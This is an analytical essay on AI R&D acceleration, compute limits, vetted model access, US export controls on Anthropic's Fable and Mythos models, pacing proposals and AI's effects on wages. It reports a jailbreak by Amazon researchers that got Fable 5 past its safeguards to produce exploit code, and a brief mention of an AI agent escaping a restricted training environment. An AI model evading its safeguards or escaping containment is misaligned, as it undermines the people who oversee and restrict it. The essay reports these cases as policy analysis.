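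A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is larger at an 80% success rate. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' charts predicted.

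Part of this discrepancy comes from how METR measures time. Its human testers are new to each task, and it says they probably take longer than a professional who already knows the project. A three-hour job for an OpenAI researcher might therefore take a newcomer a day or more. Newcomers' extra time would not explain the slower growth Naam found. His comparison relies on a few months of data from two companies, but it gives good reason to doubt that gains on tidy tasks carry over fully to research.

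More direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks examining data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

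Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include models Anthropic has not released. If he is right, comparisons of public models could miss a growing gap.

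In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. After accounting for this extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If this is right, Anthropic bought much of its speed-up, and a rival with enough money could do the same.

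### Compute and slow experiments

Because researchers need compute to test their ideas, Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes software progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead calculates how much extra labour a given speedup requires. Better software is only one source of better AI, so software progress must speed up two- to threefold to double the overall pace. If labour and compute matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

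By the same reasoning, the feedback could weaken. As ideas become harder to find, the boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, but he has changed his mind only slightly about the second, which a shortage of compute would weaken. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that compute could still become a constraint later and that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

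Davidson's inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because a speed-up that came with a large increase in research compute is poorer evidence of what would happen without that increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

Scarce compute would slow the leader without necessarily helping its rivals. In Tadepalli's model, a developer with three times as much research compute as a rival but equal labour makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had nearly that large a compute advantage over SpaceXAI, but almost none over Google DeepMind. This kind of gap would widen gradually and favour the developer with the most chips.

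Experiments also take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest speed-ups in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. In AI research, an agent can test a small change to a program in minutes, but a full-scale training run takes weeks or months, and Davidson warns that some improvements may appear only at larger scales. The weapons in Cotra's scenario are constrained even more, because somebody has to build and test them.

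### Imitation, leaks and the present closeness of the top firms

The calculation assumed that the rival stays three months behind, but rivals can copy the leader. Employees change jobs and take ideas with them, and a released model shows competitors what is possible. If ideas spread quickly enough to cut the lead to one month, the leader's advantage would be 1.33 instead of 2 three months before T, and 2 instead of 4 one month before T. Copying would therefore delay the point at which the leader pulls away by some weeks, unless copying sped up along with research.

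Anthropic evidently thinks that copying would help its competitors. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It is uncertain whether leaks would keep pace with an automated laboratory, since fewer people might need to know each idea and a rival with worse AI would take longer to use a stolen one.

A leader also gives up some of its advantage when it sells its best model, because competitors can use the model in their own research. Keeping the model internal preserves the lead, so Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use themselves.

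So far, faster research at one company has not left the others behind. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, yet its revenue growth slowed sharply that summer as users took to OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's research may have sped up as well, which would explain why neither company pulled ahead. This is good evidence that doubling the speed of research is not enough for one top firm to pull ahead of the others. It is weaker evidence about a tenfold speed-up, because under hyperbolic growth the leader is at only 1.25 times the follower's level a year before the limit date.

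### How quickly a lead could change the world

A company with much better AI still has to put it to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor developed an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which places AI in the same category as electricity and the internet.

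Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly tend to ignore the trials, while others think the trials settle the matter. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform.

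They apply the same approach to safety. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they do not want to rely mainly on aligning models or restricting who has them. They favour many kinds of defence and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but doubt that the usual tests measure it. Most of those tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on these and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. METR's failure to get a useful evaluation out of any model also suggests that AI struggles with open-ended research. As long as people have to choose the research directions, the feedback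 loop can't run faster than they can choose them.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a three-month lead matters much less than one would expect from the growth curves. A hospital or a ministry may need years to reorganise around a new model, and by then several developers will offer something as good. Wide availability would narrow the gap directly.

Their argument is less reassuring about what the leading company could do on its own. It could use a better model to improve its next one, or to find flaws in other people's software, without waiting for a hospital or a ministry to change anything. Institutions that change slowly would also be slow to respond to a company that had pulled ahead. Regulators, customers and suppliers have time to object when a company needs their cooperation, so the danger Cotra describes is greatest where a company can turn capability into power without them.

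Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test regularly with newer models. If reviewers began to accept the resulting papers, Kapoor's team would lose one of its main reasons for doubting a rapid feedback loop, though clinical trials would still take just as long.

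## How controlling AI for safety decides who holds it

Kapoor and colleagues would rather not rely on restricting who has advanced AI, but developers and governments already restrict it. A restriction can keep a dangerous tool away from attackers, but it also lets somebody decide who may use the tool, and the approved users gain something their competitors lack. The main forms of control differ in who makes that decision.

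| Form of control | Who decides | Who has access | Danger it reduces | Advantage for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | The government or governments running it | Project staff and anyone they admit | Reckless racing, theft of weights | No Western rival has comparable AI |
| Limits agreed among developers | The developers, unless a regulator takes over | The same customers, but later | Capabilities outrunning safety work | Today's leaders write the rules |
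| Release to vetted users | The developer, sometimes with officials | Organisations that pass the vetting | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Fuller or earlier use than competitors |
| Export controls | The exporting government | Its own nationals and licence holders | Use by hostile states | Domestic users stay ahead, and officials gain leverage over developers |

### One project or several

A government could merge its country's leading developers into one project, or several governments could run one together. The main argument for merging is that the leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped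 for four months to work on safety would therefore probably lose its place to another American company, while a single Western project could stop for as long and probably still be ahead of China.

Merging the Western AGI projects would end the race among Western developers, but Davidson and Rose Hadshar think its effect on the race with China is unclear (*Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, 2024). The United States would be freer to slow down, but it might instead go faster, and China might speed up in response.

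They are similarly unsure about security. A government could probably protect a model's weights from foreign spies better than a company can, and would have fewer systems to protect. But a project as large as several companies combined might have as many employees and data centres to guard, and would be a more tempting target.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that merging would concentrate power. A merged project would have no Western competitor and would be closer to the US government than today's companies are, and the rest of the world would probably get less access to advanced AI. For this reason, their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though they stress that they are very uncertain. They would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than campaign for or against a merger.

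The case for merging the leading AI companies into a government project depends on how far power would concentrate without a merger. If AI research accelerates so much that one company leaves the others behind, that company would hold a private monopoly that nobody designed, whereas a government project could at least divide authority among agencies, legislators and judges. If the leading companies stay close together, merging them would remove an existing check on their power. They are close in late 2026, which favours leaving them separate for now, though the gap may widen.

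An international project could stop any one government from directing the AI on its own. Its members would have to agree on who votes, who pays and who may use the results. If members had votes in proportion to their funding, the largest funder would dominate, and if every member had a veto, the project might be unable to react to an emergency. Countries outside it would be no better off than under a national project unless the members chose to share. Keeping any project, national or international, as the only one also requires stopping others from building their own, which in practice means controlling the supply of advanced chips.

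### One model for two groups of customers

Vetted release is much further along than any merger. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of its Mythos model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). They took part in Project Glasswing, in which selected companies use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software.

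On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two versions, both using the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When a Fable user asked about certain topics, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

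Much of this control relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. A user who words a request so that it gets past the safeguards has "jailbroken" the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock tasks that are probably harmless, from narrow ones that unlock one harmful behaviour and universal ones that unlock a whole class of them. To make the worst kinds rarer, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers then gets answers only to those requests.

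Because attackers are rare, most of the people a cautious classifier blocks are innocent. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests to find a software flaw comes from an attacker, and that a classifier blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. It would block about 500 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Tightening or loosening the classifier does not solve this, because a bank's security team and a thief may type the same words. Vetting users helps because it adds information about who is asking.

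On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, which the company had recently expanded. Anthropic therefore decides who counts as a legitimate defender or biologist, and applicants it rejects must use Fable 5.2 or a competitor's model.

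Anthropic has also loosened some restrictions on the public version. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. It continued to bar work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic evidently decided that most of the original blocks hindered ordinary biologists more than the extra safety justified. Virologists still faced the blocks unless they had access to Mythos.

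### The order of 12 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful new AI models (Fortune, 2026). Ten days later, and three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department took a far less voluntary measure.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available.

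The government cited national security, and the letter gave no further details. Officials were worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anyone who bypassed these safeguards might get the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos users, which the company said exceeded those of all but the most skilled human experts.

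Anthropic argued that the report did not show this. It tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration code. Foreigners could therefore get elsewhere anything the order denied them. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the report as, by all accounts, nothing new.

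The government's fear was partly reasonable, because Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and an official who waited for proof might act too late. But the same is true of every powerful model with safeguards, so it does not justify singling out one company, or excluding a foreign cyber defender while trusting any American. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

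### Who got the models back first

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the controls on Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access through the exemption, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

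For several days, selected American organisations had the version with fewer safeguards while the general public had neither version. This makes sense if the concern is misuse by unknown people, since a dangerous tool limited to trusted users may be safer than a milder one available to everyone. The exemption restored access for foreigners who worked for approved employers, which showed that nationality had been a poor measure of trustworthiness.

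The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and "a significant compute allocation". Foreign defenders waited longest for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on extending it to the programme's international partners.

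The order applied to allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet British citizens lost access on the same terms as Chinese citizens. The law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

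Much of the criticism in the United States concerned how the order would look from abroad. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it "cartoonish" to want to sell advanced chips to China while banning the British from American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China because of the order. If they did, a measure meant to protect an American advantage would give some of that advantage to China. The order would also give other governments and companies a reason to prefer open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off.

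Some observers suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance in its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March. Ball could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or just reflected an extreme view of national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to regard it as one.

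The precedent set by the shutdown matters more than the motive for it. A government that can take a company's main product off the market within hours has leverage over that company in every other dispute, including one over what the army may do with its AI. Bove notes that Anthropic faced the risk of another shutdown as it planned to sell shares to the public. Anthropic resisted several of the administration's demands, but a smaller company might not have.

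Competition limited the damage to customers. Those who lost access to Fable could turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or one of Anthropic's older models. If a single project had supplied all frontier AI, one letter could have cut off everyone's access to it.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the administration took a softer approach to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

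Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 on 26 June to around 20 companies that the government had approved for access. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. It agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

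The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran further tests, with OpenAI's technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) also reports that the launch was postponed from June while officials reviewed the model's security risks.

Officials gave inconsistent accounts of who had made these decisions. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the June executive order barred mandatory licensing. Yet a week earlier, Lutnick had said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

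OpenAI may well have been legally free to refuse, but the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best model offline, and most companies would cooperate in that position. An informal arrangement like this is quick and flexible, and it may have been a sensible way to test a powerful model while officials were still drafting proper rules. But a company left off a list of 20 has no published criteria to meet and no formal decision to appeal.

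Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the agency that stopped Fable and Mythos was allowing sales of high-end AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a regular process. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases by law, provided the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

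### Anthropic's restraints of November 2026

Developers can also limit themselves. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company substantially rewrote this policy in February 2026, mainly because it saw a collective action problem in which the risk depends on all frontier developers and one that slowed down alone would fall behind.

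In June, Anthropic said that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026).

By September, Amodei had concluded that the industry had to slow down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because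 authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. It has paused new launches and given outside evaluators access much like an employee's.

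As Amodei pointed out, six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but a delay of that length may hardly slow the technology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is this small because Anthropic has postponed one large training run but not the research that improves later models. A late product can still lose customers, so Anthropic's lost sales may outweigh the benefit of the extra time.

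The 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require looks more useful. Lifland's group modelled what would happen if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
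|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Because the wait applies again to every new generation, it delays later milestones by more than its own length. The effect is still modest, since researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on one model of AI progress, so the similarity between the two sets of estimates is not independent confirmation. Lifland also says his figures are medians of wide distributions.

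Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two", far more than any delay in the table. Lifland thinks even this would be too little and that making superintelligence safe would take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's original proposal to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 km/h. After reading the second essay, Häggström changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

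The waiting period and the launch pause also restrict different groups. Anthropic's researchers may use a new model to build the next one after two weeks, but customers have to wait until the company has better filters against misuse. The public could therefore fall further behind the developer during a slowdown. That would be a reasonable tradeoff for keeping a dangerous model away from attackers, but it conflicts with Cotra's proposal that companies sell any model they use themselves.

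### OpenAI's shared limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credited commercial competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power".

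To measure capability they suggest perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words or fragments of words in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A model that gave each correct word or fragment a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

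Measuring how well a model predicts ordinary text takes little compute and gives a single number, which would make an agreement to limit that ability easier to check. But a developer could respect the limit and still make its model more powerful, for instance by training it further on tasks with checkable answers or by giving it better tools, because neither has to improve the model's prediction of ordinary text.

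A shared limit on AI capability would probably narrow the gap between developers, because the leaders would have to wait at the limit while the others caught up. The gap could widen again if only the richest companies could afford to demonstrate the safeguards needed to go beyond it. The outcome depends on details missing from the proposal, which, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty for breaking the rules.

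*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) set out a more specific procedure three years earlier. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain research, and the other developers would be notified and pause related work. All would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. Because a failed test would also delay competitors, reporting bad results honestly would put a developer at less of a disadvantage. Competitors would also have a reason to dispute the results, so somebody independent would have to judge them.

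OpenAI says it incurred "a real competitive cost" in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) is more sceptical about leaving any of this to the companies. He observes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank regulation. Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which a monitor invited in by the company cannot do. Amodei now wants the government to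 be able to block both releases and internal training. Lifland expects the government's judgements to be contentious, but would still trust it more than companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

### Protection and privilege

The case for restricting access is strong in cybersecurity. If defenders get a powerful model before attackers have anything similar, they can repair many of the flaws that attackers would have found. People without access benefit too, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Project Glasswing's 150 organisations could therefore protect millions of people who never use Mythos.

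A head start of a few months helps much less against a new pathogen than against a software flaw, because the human body can't be patched the way software can. This strengthens the case for restricting some biological capabilities indefinitely. The gains from access are also easier to keep private in biology. A drug company that passes Anthropic's vetting can use the best model in its research and patent what it finds, while a laboratory that was refused has to use a weaker one. Restrictions may therefore be most necessary in biology, but they could also entrench insiders there for longest.

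David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own benefit. The June order fits poorly with this theory, since Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks because of its own warnings. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also opposes using federal law to stop states from setting stricter rules, and does not want compliance with that law to shield companies from lawsuits. A company that simply wanted protection from rules would want federal law to do both.

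Rules can still favour established companies even when those companies didn't seek them. After the order, Anthropic began drafting an industry standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The standard would score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, and Anthropic invited other developers to join. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the world's AI compute, and they and Anthropic all sell models that the standard would judge. A newcomer would also need a team to watch for jailbreaks around the clock, like the one Anthropic is setting up, which a start-up could afford much less easily than a company with billions in revenue.

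Access to Mythos has so far widened, from about 150 invited organisations in April to an open application process in November. This is some evidence against entrenchment, though vetting could still favour well-known applicants with lawyers and compliance staff. The reason for restricting a cyber capability also weakens once open-weight models have it, usually some months later, because attackers can then use it without approval. If Anthropic still required applications for that capability, it would hold back small defenders more than attackers.

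Outsiders will find it harder to judge the government's decisions. The June executive order gave the administration until August to set up a process for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". That process is classified, so if officials held back a developer's model, the developer would struggle to find out whether they had applied the same standard to a competitor's.

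## What happens to jobs, wages and the ownership of wealth

Restrictions on access determine which organisations can use the best AI. For most people, AI's economic effect will depend more on whether it replaces their work or makes that work more valuable, and on who owns the AI and the machines that run it.

Employment and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, can move separately. If total pay grows more slowly than total income, the labour share falls, even if everybody keeps their job and gets a rise.

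### How machines can raise wages and shrink labour's share

Economists often describe production with this formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital (including machines, buildings and software) and L is labour. The number a sets how much weight capital has, and r sets how easily capital can replace labour. At r = 1 the two are interchangeable. When r is negative, each is of little use without the other, like a bus and its driver. If workers earn what the last hour of work adds to output, then

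labour share = (1 − a)L^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

wage = (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1 − r)

The table shows what happens when capital per worker rises from 1 to 100, with a = 0.5. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Easy to replace workers (r = 0.5) | Hard to replace workers (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 30 times as high | 2 times as high |
| Wage | 5.5 times as high | 3.9 times as high |
| Labour share | falls from 50% to 9% | rises from 50% to 99% |

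Workers end up with higher wages in the first case, even though their share of income collapses, because the extra machines add so much to output. A falling labour share therefore doesn't prove that workers are getting poorer. It does mean that the owners of capital are gaining relative to them, which matters for power because power is partly relative.

The 99% is also unrealistic because, when r = −1, the return on an extra machine falls by more than 99.9% as the number of machines per worker rises to 100. Investors would stop buying machines long before then. When r = 0.5, the return falls by only 45%, so capital is most likely to accumulate where it can easily replace people.

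### When a machine can do the whole job

Wages rose in both columns because workers still contributed something that machines could not fully replace. Once a machine can do a worker's entire job equally well, employers have no reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs. If AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $6, a bookkeeper who used to earn $30 an hour must accept $6 an hour or find other work. If the cost of AI then halves, the most the bookkeeper can charge also halves. AI delivered over the internet would cost about the same everywhere, so poorer countries would lose much of their advantage from cheap labour.

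This cap applies only if AI can do the whole job. If AI did nine-tenths of a bookkeeper's work and a person had to do the rest, one bookkeeper could serve ten times as many clients and might earn more than before. The profession would still shrink unless demand grew tenfold, and bookkeepers' pay could drop suddenly once AI could do the last tenth.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, work out what this would do to a whole economy. They write output as

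Y = F(K, H + M)

where H is human labour and M is the labour of machines that can fully replace people. Adding machine labour lowers the wage, because labour is now more plentiful. It also raises the return on capital, and at the margin the owners of capital gain exactly what existing labour loses. If labour normally gets 60% of income, for example, doubling total labour while capital stays fixed would cut the wage by about 24% (assuming r is close to zero).

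The higher return then attracts investment. Once capital has doubled too, the wage is back to what it was before the machines arrived. People's share of income still falls towards zero, because machines do more and more of the work.

This recovery depends on being able to produce more of everything that labour needs to work with, and land is an exception. If land earned 10% of income and its supply were fixed, a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital would lower the wage by about 37%, and landowners would collect the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz add that workers could lose even if their pay kept up with the price of manufactured goods, because richer people could outbid them for housing near city centres.

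Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, is more optimistic about wages. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he argues that AGI cannot reduce workers' total pay. He imagines sending a small cross-section of the workforce to a zone without AGI, where they produce as much as they used to. If they earned less in the AGI economy than they could produce in the zone, moving them there would raise total output. An efficient economy would not leave that gain unused, so total pay must be at least as high as before.

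The argument doesn't imply that any particular occupation is safe. It also fails if people in the zone need land or energy that the AGI economy has made expensive. Restrepo accepts this, but thinks AGI would help expand their supply, and that wages and income from land together would rise in any case. A worker who rents wouldn't receive the income from land, however, and could still become poorer. The two papers agree that scarce resources could make workers poorer, and differ mainly over how scarce those resources would be.

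### How far labour's share could fall

Restrepo's model assumes that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, including physical and social work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy production, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, live performance and, he suggests, academic economics may be supplementary.

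All bottleneck work is eventually automated in this model, while people may keep some supplementary work. A worker who competes directly with AI earns the value of the compute needed to replace them. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than that, or firms would automate those jobs too. Output keeps growing with compute while pay is capped, so the labour share tends to zero. In the limit it cannot exceed

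human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

where human compute is the amount needed to reproduce everything people can do.

Restrepo's own figures suggest that this could take a while. He puts a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, and all the world's computers at about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much compute as the computers, so the formula would allow a labour share of almost 100%. If the world's compute doubled every year, the limit would take between 13 and 23 years to fall to 50%. This is a rough calculation, and the limit would fall sooner if AI needs much less compute than a brain for the same work, as it may.

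Other economists dispute the first assumption. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that movement and perception are much harder for computers than reasoning. If some physical bottleneck work stayed too expensive to automate, labour's share of income would settle above zero. How much this helps workers depends on robotics, because a plumber's advantage lasts only until a robot can do plumbing cheaply.

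*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having people verify what AI produces. Companies that use large amounts of unchecked AI labour would get output that looks valuable but isn't. People would therefore keep an essential role in setting goals, checking results and accepting legal liability. The argument is most convincing for open-ended work, where AI is weakest, and less so for programming or mathematics, where computers can already do much of the checking. Even where people must check the output, only a few might be needed.

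### Who would own the rest

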